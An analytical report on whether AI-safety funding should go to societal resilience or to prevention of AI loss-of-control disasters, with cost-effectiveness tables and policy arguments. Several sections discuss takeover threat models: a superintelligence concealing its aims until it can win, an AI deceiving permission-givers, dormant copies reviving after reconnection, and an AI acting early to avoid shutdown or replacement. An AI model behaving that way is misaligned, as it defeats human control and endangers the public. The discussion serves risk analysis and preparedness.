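In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (July 2025), Somani, Friedman and colleagues found that governments had no shared framework for recognising a loss of control and no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommended an agreed definition, mandatory reporting, regular drills and better ways to contain an AI.

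Governments have made some progress on definitions and reporting. *The Loss of Control Playbook* notes that loss of control now appears in a California law, a US Senate bill and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Gruetzemacher adopts the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but says that experts still don't generally agree on one. The California law, SB 53, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or to warn a public authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. A report after 15 days can help people learn from an incident, but it comes too late for an emergency response. Even 24 hours is long compared with the seven minutes in which NotPetya did most of its damage at Maersk.

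The threshold is still missing, at least in the three European countries whose officials took part in the 2026 exercises. Shamir and colleagues also found that governments there depended on an AI developer's own account of how dangerous its model was. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) offers one possible threshold, defining an AI catastrophe as an event that could be expected to kill at least dozens of people or cause billions of dollars of damage. This definition is consistent with the top tier of China's national plan for natural disasters.

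Deaths and costs are hard to count in the first hours, when a decision would be most useful. Governments could add a trigger that operators can see immediately, such as several utilities in different sectors losing control of their equipment within the same hour. This trigger would sometimes cause false alarms, but officials could start with cheap measures, such as staffing the radio network and calling in repair crews.

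## What are the arguments for and against spending AI safety money on resilience?

Some donors, governments and companies set aside money for making AI less dangerous, and Gruetzemacher notes that AI safety work has concentrated almost entirely on prevention. Whether funders should move some of that money to resilience, such as radio networks, spare equipment and repair crews, depends largely on what kind of disaster they expect and on whether anyone would be left to recover from it.

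### Would anyone be left to recover?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the starkest case for prevention in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that if anyone uses methods like today's to build a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". They expect it to have goals that its makers did not intend, and not to start a fight until it expected to win. Engineers usually make a technology safe by learning from accidents, but in their view nobody would survive this one to learn from it. They therefore want governments to agree to stop anyone from building a superintelligence.

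If they are right, a plan for restarting the grid addresses the wrong danger, because the AI would still be present during repairs and might be using the electricity itself.

Vermeer also puts prevention first, for a more practical reason. He looked for ways to stop a rogue AI that had already spread around the world. He considered shutting down the internet, detonating nuclear weapons at high altitude, and using specialised AI programs to compete with the rogue AI or remove it. He found nothing reliable, and concluded that "it will be imperative that we never encounter such a crisis". But he studied only actions that could have a global effect and that the United States could take alone and at short notice. He left out local steps, such as cutting power to particular data centres, though he thought these would probably be critical to any overall strategy.

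Many AI disasters would leave survivors. A criminal who uses AI to attack a power grid still has to live in the world afterwards, and a faulty update has no goals. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that anyone predicting extinction has to explain both how the disaster starts and why intervention, survival and recovery would all fail, even though people live in many places and in very different conditions.

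Sienicki and Sienicki also describe an outcome in which everyone survives but humanity permanently loses its influence over the future. This could happen gradually, without any blackouts, as people hand more decisions to AI. Stored fuel would not help in that case, but manual operation might help a little, because a society that can run its waterworks without AI can still choose to switch the AI off.

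Gruetzemacher disputes the assumption that a superintelligence would be unstoppable. He divides losses of control into those that people could reverse at extreme cost and those that they could not reverse, and thinks better engineering could make some of the irreversible ones reversible. "We do not need to outsmart a superintelligent system", he writes, if its access to machines depends on physical and mathematical limits that it cannot get around. For example, robots could be built to stop working unless they regularly receive coded permission from equipment that people control, and power plants could have physical shutdown controls that nobody can override through a network.

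*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* adds that such defences, if they worked, would also protect people from a superintelligence that obeyed a hostile government or a company trying to seize power. Research on making AI follow its owner's intentions would not do that.

An AI might get around these defences by deceiving the people who give the permissions, and Gruetzemacher recognises that manipulation would remain a danger. A superintelligence might also find a route that nobody had thought to close, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect. Although Gruetzemacher calls these measures resilience, they are mostly meant to keep an AI out. Spending on them does not provide the generators, paper records or food that people would need if the defences failed.

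### The case for several layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe three layers of protection. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming a global one, and resilience lets enough people survive to rebuild. Extinction requires all three to fail, so

P(extinction) = P(catastrophe) × P(it becomes global) × P(it kills everyone)

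Each later probability assumes that the earlier layers have failed. If the three probabilities are 10 percent, 20 percent and 5 percent, the chance of extinction is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.1 percent.

*Defense in depth*, a summary of the idea, explains that halving any of the three numbers halves the total risk, however large or small that number was. Cutting the last from 5 to 2.5 percent therefore does as much good as cutting the first from 10 to 5 percent. If thousands of people already work on the first and hardly anyone works on the last, the last is probably cheaper to halve. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that people can usually reduce the risk most by "splitting our budget between all defence layers".

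The paper uses "resilience" more narrowly than usual. Testing a black start or keeping offline backups would mostly count as response, because these measures stop a disaster from growing. Learning to grow food without industry would count as resilience. The paper's conclusion supports spending on both response and resilience.

The formula can mislead when one set of numbers covers very different dangers. Suppose that the figures above describe attacks and accidents, and that there is also a 1 percent chance of a hostile superintelligence that gets through the other two layers every time. The total chance of extinction is then about 1.1 percent. Halving the last number for attacks and accidents lowers the total only to 1.05 percent, while halving the chance of the superintelligence lowers it to 0.6 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept this arithmetic and still spend almost everything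 on prevention.

Resilience looks better to someone who also cares about disasters that most people survive. In the example, attacks and accidents have a 2 percent chance of causing a global catastrophe, twice the chance for the superintelligence. Nearly all of those catastrophes would leave survivors who needed water, food and power.

### Can society adapt as dangerous AI spreads?

Another argument for resilience is that it is difficult to restrict powerful AI to a few careful developers. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, expect this to get harder because training a model with any given level of ability keeps getting cheaper. The computing for GPT-3, a language model from 2020, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models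 with more computing power than GPT-3 used. If this continued, a government that wanted to control every model above a fixed level of ability would eventually have to supervise small firms and even individuals.

Controls on models also block good uses. A model that refuses to discuss viruses is less useful to a terrorist, but also to a student or a scientist looking for a treatment.

Bernardi and colleagues therefore want society to adapt, by which they mean reducing the harm an AI capability does once people have it. Their examples for AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure include detecting intruders sooner, sharing warnings, giving hospitals backup power and holding drills for restarting the grid. They do not assess how well each measure would work.

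Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that resilience should be the main approach to catastrophic risk. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because institutions adopt new technology slowly. They think restricting AI to a few companies would be hard to enforce and would make everyone depend on those companies, so one failure could affect far more people.

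The main weakness of adaptation is that it can be slow. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that societies took decades to act against smoking after the harm was widely understood, and that AI may create problems faster than institutions can respond. They suggest that defenders use the best models to find and fix flaws before similar models reach everyone else. This works only if somebody controls access to the best models in the meantime. The best models are only about half a year ahead of downloadable ones. That may be long enough for a software company to fix many flaws, but not for a water utility to replace its old controllers. Adaptation therefore needs some prevention to give defenders more time, and Bernardi and colleagues recommend both.

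It is also hard to tell when a society has adapted enough. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, proposed measuring how exposed a country is to AI risks, how well it could cope with a shock, and how well it is preparing for later ones. They tried this on Australia with public data and found things to improve, such as cybersecurity practice in government, but had no benchmark for deciding whether the country was ready. Funders of resilience likewise have no agreed score to show what their money achieved.

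### Could people survive a deliberate shutdown?

One argument for resilience is that it could help governments stop a dangerous AI, which might require turning off networks that their people need. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to order a shutdown if they know the population can get through it. Food stocks and backup power could then reduce the danger from the AI itself, as well as the suffering during the shutdown. This argument applies far less to storms or ordinary hackers.

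He sorts containment measures by how much they disrupt. The mildest affect at most one data centre. More serious ones restrict data centres, communications or robots across a wide area. The most extreme shut down electricity and production, and would probably harm billions of people by interrupting their medical care, food and water. He suggests that leaders should use a measure only when the AI threatens roughly as much damage as the measure would do.

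Suppose an AI has a probability p of killing D people if nobody stops it, and a shutdown has a probability s of stopping it but would itself kill C people. Counting only deaths, the shutdown is worthwhile if

p × s × D > C

Suppose an AI might kill 20 million people, and a shutdown would have a 50 percent chance of stopping it but would itself kill one million. Leaders should act only if they think the AI is at least 10 percent likely to kill those 20 million. If preparation cut the deaths from the shutdown to 200,000, they should act at 2 percent. Leaders would probably have only weak evidence at first, so a lower threshold could let them act days earlier, when the AI had spread to fewer machines.

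The lower threshold also means more false alarms. In the same example, if leaders acted every time the danger reached 2 percent, 49 out of 50 shutdowns would be unnecessary, and each would kill 200,000 people.

The argument fails when s is close to zero, because no amount of stored food makes a shutdown worthwhile if it would not work. Vermeer doubted that even a very disruptive global shutdown would work. Local measures are more promising, so preparing a region to lose its data centres for a week is easier to justify than preparing the world to lose its internet. He also warned that shutting down the internet without preparation would do massive economic harm, and that the harm to people would depend on which services failed and for how long. Preparation can reduce both the economic harm and the harm to people.

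Nobody knows how leaders would decide in a real crisis. The officials and analysts in Smith and colleagues' exercise worried about switching off everything along with the AI, but they knew nobody would die because of their choice.

Making shutdowns survivable could make them easier to abuse. Iran's national network, for example, let the government cut access to the global internet during protests while most card payments continued. A democracy that prepares for a shutdown should specify in law who can order one, on what evidence, and when it must end.

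Gruetzemacher also hopes that credible plans would deter an AI from trying to take over. This is speculative, because the AI would have to know about the plans, care about being stopped and think it had a better option. He notes that an AI expecting its developers to replace it soon might take large risks, and the threat of a shutdown might make such an AI act sooner. A funder should treat deterrence as a possible bonus, not a reason to fund the plans.

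### Would preparation make people careless?

Economists call it "moral hazard" when protection against a loss leads people to take more risks. For example, a driver with good insurance may take less care. Resilience might have this effect if politicians or AI companies came to believe that society could cope with a disaster.

Climate policy has had a similar debate. Al Gore, later the US vice president, wrote in 1992 that relying on adaptation to climate change was "a kind of laziness". Adaptation now receives about 27 percent of climate finance, according to an OECD estimate that Bernardi and colleagues cite. Countries still spend heavily on cutting emissions, so adaptation has not replaced prevention, but nobody can know whether they would have spent more on prevention if they had ignored adaptation.

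Buying generators for hospitals would not make an AI company much more careless, because the company would pay little of the cost of a blackout either way. The more plausible danger is that a company or government could use a resilience programme as an excuse to avoid regulation. Resilience appeals to people who do not want to slow AI down. For example, the RAND paper *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI industry more resilient without restricting its pace. Gruetzemacher likes resilience partly because it is politically easier than a pause. That is a good reason to fund it if a pause is impossible, but not if it replaces rules that could have passed.

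If resilience cuts the damage from a collapse by 20 percent, extra carelessness would cancel the benefit only if it made a collapse at least 25 percent more likely (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25), which would be a large effect.

The answer changes if carelessness also makes an AI takeover more likely. Suppose a takeover that nobody survives is a tenth as likely as a collapse but 100 times as bad, and resilience does nothing against it. If the expected harm of a collapse is 1 unit, that of a takeover is 10, and resilience reduces the total from 11 to 10.8. A 2 percent increase in the chance of both events would wipe out that gain. People who expect a takeover therefore have much more reason to worry about even slight carelessness than people who mainly expect blackouts. Nobody has measured how large the effect is for AI.

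### Who should pay?

Governments and utilities own or regulate the infrastructure, have far more money than AI safety donors, and already prepare for storms and war. If a donor buys a utility a generator that the utility would have bought a year later, the donation adds only one year of protection. It may even delay purchases by other utilities, if they start waiting for donations.

But utilities have too little reason to pay for all the resilience that society needs. Americans buy roughly $4 worth of electricity per person per day, so utilities lose about that much in sales during a blackout. GovAI estimates that the economy loses about $143 per person per day. A utility that considered only its lost sales would therefore count 3 percent of the damage. Bengio and colleagues note more generally that the benefits of resilience are spread so widely that each organisation tends to invest too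 little. Governments can correct this with tax credits, promises to buy equipment, or laws that make companies liable for harm.

AI companies could pay as well, since they create some of the risk. Liability would be hard to enforce after a collapse, because investigators might never prove which model caused it, and the damage could exceed what any company could pay. A government could avoid both problems by collecting a levy from large AI developers before any disaster, similar to Finland's levy on energy. Voluntary contributions from the industry are useful too, but they should not give the companies a say in whether regulation is still needed.

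That leaves AI safety donors a smaller role, paying for things that governments and utilities have neglected. Gruetzemacher points out that researchers have studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, but no state has acted on their findings. Suppose a $500,000 study has a 5 percent chance of leading a regulator to require $100 million of backup equipment. On average, the study would produce $5 million of equipment, ten times what the donor could have bought directly. Customers or taxpayers would still have to pay for the equipment, so it needs to be worth $100 million to them. Bernardi and colleagues want governments, philanthropists and companies all to contribute, which is reasonable as long as donors don't end up paying indefinitely for routine supplies such as diesel.

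### Does it matter that AI is the cause?

Resilience measures can help in many kinds of disaster. A generator, for example, works equally well after a storm and after an AI-assisted attack. *No Place to Hide?* compared how well different places could withstand nuclear war, large volcanic eruptions, pandemics, large cyberattacks and several other disasters. Largely the same features helped against many of them, including growing enough food, governing well and not depending on a single critical system. *Extinction of the human species* argues that a civilisation that handles lesser catastrophes well will be better able to face one that could kill everybody.

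Resilience work overlaps with ordinary disaster preparation, so a sceptic could conclude that AI safety funders should leave it to people who work on disasters. But the overlap is also an argument for funding it, because a town's backup generator would still be useful in a storm even if AI never caused a collapse. Money spent on finding hidden goals in AI models would be far less useful in that case.

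The features that make a country resilient can conflict. *No Place to Hide?* found that isolation protects a country from many disasters, but that even Australia, which did well against the widest range of them, would need trade and cooperation with other countries. A country that cut its data links to keep out an AI might lose the ability to order and pay for imported medicines.

Some preparations do depend on the cause. After an AI-caused collapse, unlike after a storm, engineers may be unable to trust their screens, and an attacker may be trying to undo their repairs. They may need copies of software from before a suspected break-in, a way to check that a voice on the radio is human, and tools that work without the AI they normally use. A disaster agency that plans only for floods and storms would have little reason to buy any of these. Jackson wants resilience to be a core part of national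 AI strategy, and these gaps are a good reason to involve AI specialists. AI safety funders have a much stronger reason to pay for this work than for ordinary generators.

### Could restoring the networks bring the AI back?

Faster recovery could be dangerous if, as Gruetzemacher warns, dormant copies of a hostile AI restarted once the networks returned. The AI might also have learned from its first attempt. Money spent on restoring networks quickly could then help the AI as much as it helped people.

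The danger is a reason to choose carefully which kind of resilience to buy. Suppose investigators need 30 days to check the networks, but people can manage offline for only seven. Officials will have to reconnect on the eighth day, whatever the investigators have found. Local generators, paper records and manual controls could let people wait the full 30 days, whereas faster automatic reconnection makes a premature restart more likely.

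Officials could also restore services in stages. Gruetzemacher suggests that they might restore power before reconnecting networks, and restart computers in a limited "safe mode" until engineers had checked them. In the worst case, people could replace the affected equipment, though he doubts that anyone would accept the cost unless the disaster had already come close to ending civilisation.

Nobody has a reliable test for whether a capable AI is gone from a large network, so even 30 days might not be enough. But that problem would exist with or without resilience, and people short of food and water would be under more pressure to risk restarting the network while the AI might still be on it.

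### Which disagreements can evidence settle?

Several of these disputes are factual and could be tested now. Researchers could show a resilience plan to some legislators but not others, then compare the two groups' support for AI regulation. Economists could study whether utilities that receive grants spend less of their own money. A government could disconnect a region's data centres for a few hours, with plenty of warning, and record which essential services stopped. That would give leaders a much better idea of the harm a longer shutdown would cause.

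Other disagreements arise because people expect different kinds of AI. Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind a system that can outthink everyone and plan around their defences. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly enough for institutions to adjust. Gruetzemacher's containment plans suit something in between, an AI dangerous enough to justify cutting off networks but still dependent on equipment people can reach. All of their advice is sensible for the kind of AI they describe.

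People can break the disagreement into smaller questions, some of which can be tested even though no superintelligence exists. Sienicki and Sienicki list conditions that an AI would have to meet to threaten humanity by itself, including autonomy, access to outside systems, the ability to persist and strategic skill. Two people might agree about how quickly AI is becoming more capable but disagree about whether it could keep running after its data centres lost power. Developers can test some of these abilities in secure settings as models improve, and funders could change their budgets as the results come in.

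The case for resilience also depends on moral values. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that on many moral views extinction would be far worse than the deaths alone would make it, because it would also prevent all future generations from existing. Someone who holds such a view may accept every factual claim in favour of resilience and still care more about a 1 percent chance of extinction than about a 2 percent chance of a catastrophe that most people survive.

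## What does a dollar of resilience buy compared with a dollar of prevention?

A funder can compare prevention with resilience by estimating how much each would reduce the chance of a lasting catastrophe, then dividing by its cost. The most direct attempt is the 2021 study by Denkenberger and colleagues, which compared preparing for a worldwide loss of industry with research on AI safety. Its results depend heavily on who supplied the estimates.

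### The cheapest factor to halve

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' formula also works for a catastrophe from which society never recovers. Its three factors become the chance that the catastrophe starts, the chance that nobody contains it, and the chance that society does not recover. Halving any one of them halves the total risk, so the best purchase is the halving that costs least. In a hypothetical case, the first halving costs $2 billion for prevention, $500 million for containment and $100 million for recovery, and a second halving of the same factor costs ten times as much.

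The prices in this example are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. At these prices, a funder should spend the first $100 million on recovery, the next $500 million on containment, and the next $1 billion on recovery again. That $1.6 billion would cut the risk to an eighth, while starting with prevention would take $2 billion to cut it to a half. But if a research breakthrough let prevention halve the risk for $50 million, prevention would come first.

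The factors can also affect each other. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the same institutions and infrastructure may support both prevention and recovery. An attack that destroys control rooms and telephones is harder to contain and leaves people with less to rebuild with. If society fails to recover from 5 percent of ordinary disasters but from 30 percent of the ones that escape containment, a planner who uses the 5 percent figure will underestimate the risk sixfold. But a telephone system that works without the public network might halve both the chance that a disaster escapes containment and the chance that society then fails to recover, which would cut the risk to a quarter for the price of one system.

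### How the 2021 study works

Denkenberger and colleagues measured harm as a share of humanity's long-term potential, which includes the lives of future generations. A 10 percent loss could mean a one in ten chance that civilisation never recovers. They gave most inputs as ranges. A computer calculated the result 32,000 times, drawing a new value from each range every time, to produce a spread of results.

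For AI safety, they adapted an earlier model of how much adding researchers would reduce the risk. They estimated the value of the next dollar after the field had already received $3 billion. By their figures, another $100 million would preserve between 0.00008 and 0.05 percent of humanity's potential.

For loss of industry, they made two versions. The first mostly used Denkenberger's estimates and a poll of people at a conference. The second used inputs from Anders Sandberg, another of the researchers. The table gives the averages.

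| Input | Denkenberger and the poll | Sandberg |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per year of losing nearly all the world's industry | 0.3% | 0.09% |
| Share of humanity's potential lost if that happens | 16% | 7% |
| Share of that loss avoided by preparing | 40% | 3% |
| Chance per year of losing a tenth of the world's industry | 3% | 0.4% |
| Cost of preparing | $30 million | $50 million |
| Years the preparations last | 25 | 20 |

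Multiplying the first three rows gives the yearly benefit of being prepared for a near-total loss. It is about 0.02 percent of humanity's potential in the first version and 0.0002 percent in the second. Most of this hundredfold difference comes from the third row, the estimate of how well the preparations would work.

The money would pay for shortwave radios, tested instructions for living without industry, and government plans for feeding and relocating people, but not for restarting a power grid or rebuilding computers. The study therefore can't show whether generators or offline backups are better value than AI safety research.

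The next table compares the value of preparing for a loss of industry with that of spending on AI safety. "Confidence" is the share of model runs in which preparing did better.

| Money spent on loss of industry | Denkenberger and the poll | Sandberg |
|---|---|---|
| The next dollar | 5,000 times as valuable on average; over 99% confidence | 20 times; 99% |
| The whole programme | 100 times; 95% | 0.2 times; 76% |
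| The last dollar of the programme | 20 times; 88% | 0.05 times; 50% |

### Do the results hold up?

Sandberg is 76 percent confident that the full programme beats AI safety, yet by his estimates it is only a fifth as valuable on average. Both can be true because his estimate for AI safety has a much wider range. Suppose one grant always does 2 units of good, while another does 1 unit nine times out of ten and 100 units the tenth time. The first grant wins 90 percent of the time, but the second does 10.9 units of good on average. A funder who wants to do the most good on average should go by the ratios, which here favour AI safety.

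The first dollar is worth more than the last because the researchers assumed logarithmic returns, meaning that the value of another dollar is inversely proportional to the total already spent. They thought that people had spent less than $100,000 on these preparations, mostly in volunteers' time. With logarithmic returns, the 30 millionth dollar is worth a 300th as much as the 100,000th.

The rule is sensible for a field with many possible projects, because people tend to do the best ones first. But it overrates neglected work, since the value it gives the next dollar rises without limit as past spending approaches zero, even for a useless project. The answer also depends on what counts as past spending. The researchers mention that work on organic farming and on open designs for basic machinery could be worth tens of millions of dollars to the programme. The formula is a weaker argument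 for spending the first dollars than their claim that very cheap and useful steps remain, such as collecting instructions for making hand tools and giving them to governments and to radio owners with backup power.

The same rule shows where spending should stop, which is when the ratio falls to 1. Sandberg's ratio is 20 at $100,000, so it reaches 1 at about $2 million. Denkenberger's reaches 1 at roughly $500 million. Judged on averages, both versions support a small programme, but only Denkenberger's supports spending between about $2 million and $500 million.

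The conference poll is a weak source for the first version. In 2018, people at a San Francisco conference on effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, heard a presentation about loss of industry. They then estimated the harm with and without about $30 million of preparation. They chose from four ranges, the highest being 10 to 100 percent of humanity's potential, and the researchers replaced each range with a single number, such as 30 percent for the highest. If someone expected preparation to cut the loss from 50 to 20 percent, this counted as no benefit because both figures are in the highest range, whereas a cut from 12 to 8 percent crossed into a lower range and counted as a fall from 30 to 3 percent. The resulting 40 percent could therefore be far too high or too low. People who have just heard a talk about a neglected danger also seem more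 likely to overrate the solution than to underrate it.

The result depends even more on a less obvious assumption about smaller disasters, which disable a tenth of the world's industry. In the first version, they account for over two-thirds of the average yearly benefit. The researchers put the average chance of one at 3 percent a year and took the harm, 13 percent of humanity's potential, from a separate survey about a 10 percent shortfall in food. If the chance had been 3 percent a year since 1945, the world would have had only about a 9 percent chance of avoiding such a disaster for the next 80 years (0.97⁸⁰ ≈ 0.09). It arguably has avoided one, apart from the brief shutdowns of 2020. At Sandberg's 0.4 percent a year, the chance of avoiding one is 73 percent. His figure therefore fits the record much better, though the record is weak evidence about new dangers such as AI-assisted attacks.

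The probabilities aren't scientifically settled either. The researchers cite one estimate that a solar storm as strong as the one that damaged telegraph lines in 1859 happens about once in 3,000 years, and another that it happens more than once a century. They knew of no numerical estimate of the probability of a coordinated cyberattack that disables a tenth of the world's industry.

Denkenberger co-founded ALLFED, the nonprofit that had done nearly all the earlier work and would be an obvious recipient of new money. The researchers acknowledge their connection to the field, but respond that two of the four have also published on AI safety and that one version uses outside opinions. Both points are fair, but the outside opinions came from the poll. The programme's rating is also 500 times as high in the version with Denkenberger's inputs as in Sandberg's.

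When they made several inputs pessimistic at once, AI safety became the better use of the next dollar only after they had changed seven inputs in the first version or four in the second. This suggests that a single mistaken input would not change the result. But the same person chose most of the inputs in each version, and someone who is too optimistic about one is likely to be too optimistic about others. The researchers also expect that uncertainty about the model would lower their confidence figures.

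They also make a more modest argument that avoids most of these objections. Funders already pay for work on engineered pandemics and asteroids without requiring it to be more cost-effective than AI safety. Preparing for loss of industry could merit funding on the same basis, even if AI safety is the better buy.

### Who is paying for what in 2026?

The money available has changed a great deal since 2021. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, held about $167 billion at the end of 2025, making it the largest American charity by assets, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave away only about $41 million that year. In the eight months to early December 2026, it approved $1 billion in grants for all its programmes and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's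 *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026).

Part of this goes to a programme called AI resilience. Earlier in the year, Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI who moved to the Foundation, wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the programme was finalising more than $130 million in grants on pandemics, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. The Foundation has also promised a combined $25 billion over the coming years for AI resilience and curing diseases, but has not said how it will divide the money.

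One recipient is SecureBio, a nonprofit that received $17.2 million to expand a system for detecting new pathogens early. SecureBio also evaluates the biological risks of AI models, including OpenAI's. It promises in *Building a three day early warning* that the grant will not influence what it says about any company's models.

None of the four areas covers restoring power, communications or computing after a collapse. The cybersecurity work is meant to protect organisations that can't afford good defences. Kott and Linkov would call this protection hardening. The $130 million for "resilience" therefore doesn't mean that recovery is well funded.

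OpenAI, the company, announced a separate $1 billion for cyber defence in September 2026. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* describes it as subsidised access to its security models and products, plus training, technical support and partnerships. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reports that the money will go first to operators of essential services in the United States. If America's 3,300 electric utilities shared all of it equally, and none went to water utilities or hospitals, each would get about $300,000.

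A billion dollars of discounted software is also worth less than a billion in cash, because a utility can't use it to hire an engineer or replace an old controller. Utilities may not be able to pay for these themselves. *Sam Altman pitches utilities on AI grid defense* (Mak, 2026) reports that regulators limit how much of the cost of new technology utilities can recover from customers. A grant for staff or equipment might therefore help a small utility more than another software licence.

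Independent AI safety groups work with smaller sums. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of just over $10 million, set up by leading AI companies and philanthropists in 2023. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, one of the groups that investigated the attack on Hugging Face for OpenAI, runs on a single $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. AI companies also do a lot of safety research themselves, but its cost is hard to separate from that of their other research.

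Much more money goes to ordinary cyber defence than to any of this. Companies and governments worldwide spend roughly $200 billion a year on it, and CISA alone had a budget of about $3 billion in 2025.

According to Stan, Coefficient Giving's chief executive projects that wealth from AI will add about $40 billion a year to American giving, for all causes, if Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public. One percent of that, $400 million a year, would pay for the whole programme in the 2021 study eight times over. For projects of that size, the bottleneck may soon be finding competent people to do the work.

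Nearly all the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is in OpenAI shares or rights to them. If AI caused a collapse of digital infrastructure, those shares would probably lose much of their value just when people needed help, and nobody could sell them while the stock exchange was offline. Money for recovery is therefore more useful if donors spend it before a collapse.

### Rerunning the comparison

The table below shows how the 2021 ratios would change under four cumulative assumptions. The new figures are illustrative. A ratio above 1 means preparing for loss of industry is more cost-effective on average.

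| Assumption | Next dollar, Denkenberger | Next dollar, Sandberg | Last dollar, Denkenberger | Last dollar, Sandberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 5,000 | 20 | 20 | 0.05 |
| Spending on AI safety has reached $12 billion, not $3 billion | 20,000 | 80 | 80 | 0.2 |
| People have already spent $1 million on loss of industry, not $100,000 | 2,000 | 8 | 80 | 0.2 |
| The preparations are useful for only five years | 400 | 2 | 16 | 0.05 |
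| A dollar of AI safety prevents twice as much harm, because the risk is twice as high | 200 | 1 | 8 | 0.025 |

The second row applies logarithmic returns to AI safety as well, so each additional dollar is worth less as spending on the field grows. The fourth row is for people who expect AI to transform the world or end it within a few years, which makes radios that would have lasted until 2050 worth much less to them. The last row assumes that the value of research rises in proportion to the risk. But if the risk is higher because the problem is harder than people thought, a dollar of research might achieve no more than before.

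AI could also make a loss of industry more likely. If it tripled the yearly chance of both the complete and the partial loss, every ratio in the table would triple. But the attacks of 2025 and 2026 were tiny compared with either loss, and even the week-long American blackout in GovAI's scenario would be much smaller.

The two risks also overlap, because preparations that made a deliberate shutdown survivable would also reduce the harm from AI. The study does not count any of that benefit toward resilience, and nobody has estimated how large it is.

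Under Sandberg's estimates, the four changes together cut the value of the next dollar spent on resilience from 20 times that of a dollar spent on AI safety to about the same. Under Denkenberger's, the dollar spent on resilience is still worth much more. Finding out whether the preparations work would do more to settle the comparison than better estimates of AI risk would, because the two estimates of how well they work differ by a factor of 13.

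### What particular purchases cost

The measures in the next table are useful in storms, fires, ordinary hacks and wars, as well as in an AI-caused collapse. The prices are rough estimates.

| Purchase | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Printed contact lists** | A few dollars per office | Maersk's office phones failed with its network |
| **Offline copy of 858 terabytes** | About $10,000 for tapes and a drive, plus staff time | Strong: South Korea lost this much for want of a copy |
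| **Full test of a self-starting power plant** | Perhaps tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars | Strong: untested units failed in several real blackouts |
| **One-megawatt generator for a waterworks** | About $500,000, plus fuel and upkeep | Strong: Ukrainian cities rely on them |
| **Spare large transformer** | $5 million to $10 million | Good for attacks with weapons, weak for purely digital ones |

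The measures below would matter mainly if industry failed across a continent or the whole world. The costs come from Denkenberger and colleagues.

| Purchase | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Worldwide shortwave radio network** | $5 million | Amateurs have relayed messages after hurricanes, but nobody has tried a network like this |
| **Government plans for food and relocation** | $1 million to $30 million | Wartime evacuations, with working trains |
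| **Protecting the American grid from solar storms and electromagnetic pulses** | About $20 billion | Solar storms have destroyed transformers |
| **The same protection worldwide** | About $100 billion | As above |

Ordinary disasters alone can justify most of the first group. Suppose a $500,000 generator would keep water running during a blackout in a town of 50,000 people. If the town has a 2 percent chance each year of a five-day blackout, and losing water costs $20 per person per day, the generator saves an average of 0.02 × 5 × 50,000 × $20, or $100,000 a year. Over 20 years that is four times the purchase price. If AI adds another 0.5 percent a year to the chance of such a blackout, the saving rises by $25,000 a year. AI then accounts for only a fifth of the generator's value, so the generator is worth buying even if the town council dismisses the danger from AI.

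Spare transformers can be a sensible purchase for a utility but not for a charity. In the earlier example of a city that lost a fifth of its supply, spares prevented about 143 million person-days of outage. Suppose engineers could have avoided nine-tenths of that by rerouting power, so that the spares were needed to prevent only the remaining 14 million. If two spares together cost $10 million and have a 3 percent chance of being needed during their lifetime, they prevent an average of 420,000 person-days of outage, at about $24 per person-day. GovAI puts the economic loss at $143 per person-day, so the spares save on average about six times what they cost.

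Resilience looks much worse to a donor who measures results in lives saved. At one death per 100,000 person-days, roughly the rate in past blackouts, $24 per person-day comes to $2.4 million per life saved. That is well below the $10 million or more that American regulators often accept, but far above the $900 to $7,000 that Denkenberger and colleagues cite for good global health charities. To match a charity that saves a life for $5,000, a resilience measure would have to prevent a person-day of outage for five cents. A printed contact list or a backup tape might do that, but a transformer would not unless the blackout lasted long enough to raise the death rate almost 500-fold.

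Measures for extreme disasters can seem cheap. Sandberg thinks $50 million would avoid 3 percent of the long-term harm from a global loss of industry, or about $17 million per percentage point. Even if $100 billion of grid protection avoided all of that harm, each point would cost $1 billion. This comparison understates the value of grid protection, because keeping the power on would also spare people alive today from hunger and economic ruin. But grid protection does little against a pandemic or a cyberattack.

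The radio network is cheap partly because it contains so little. The plan has ten large stations, which can transmit across oceans, and 4,000 receivers, each connected to a laptop and a printer. The researchers calculate that 80 percent of the world's population would live within about 40 kilometres of a receiver, a day's journey without motor transport. Each receiver would serve about 1.6 million of them on average. For the plan to work, someone would have to copy the printed instructions by hand or read them aloud in town after town, and people would have to believe them.

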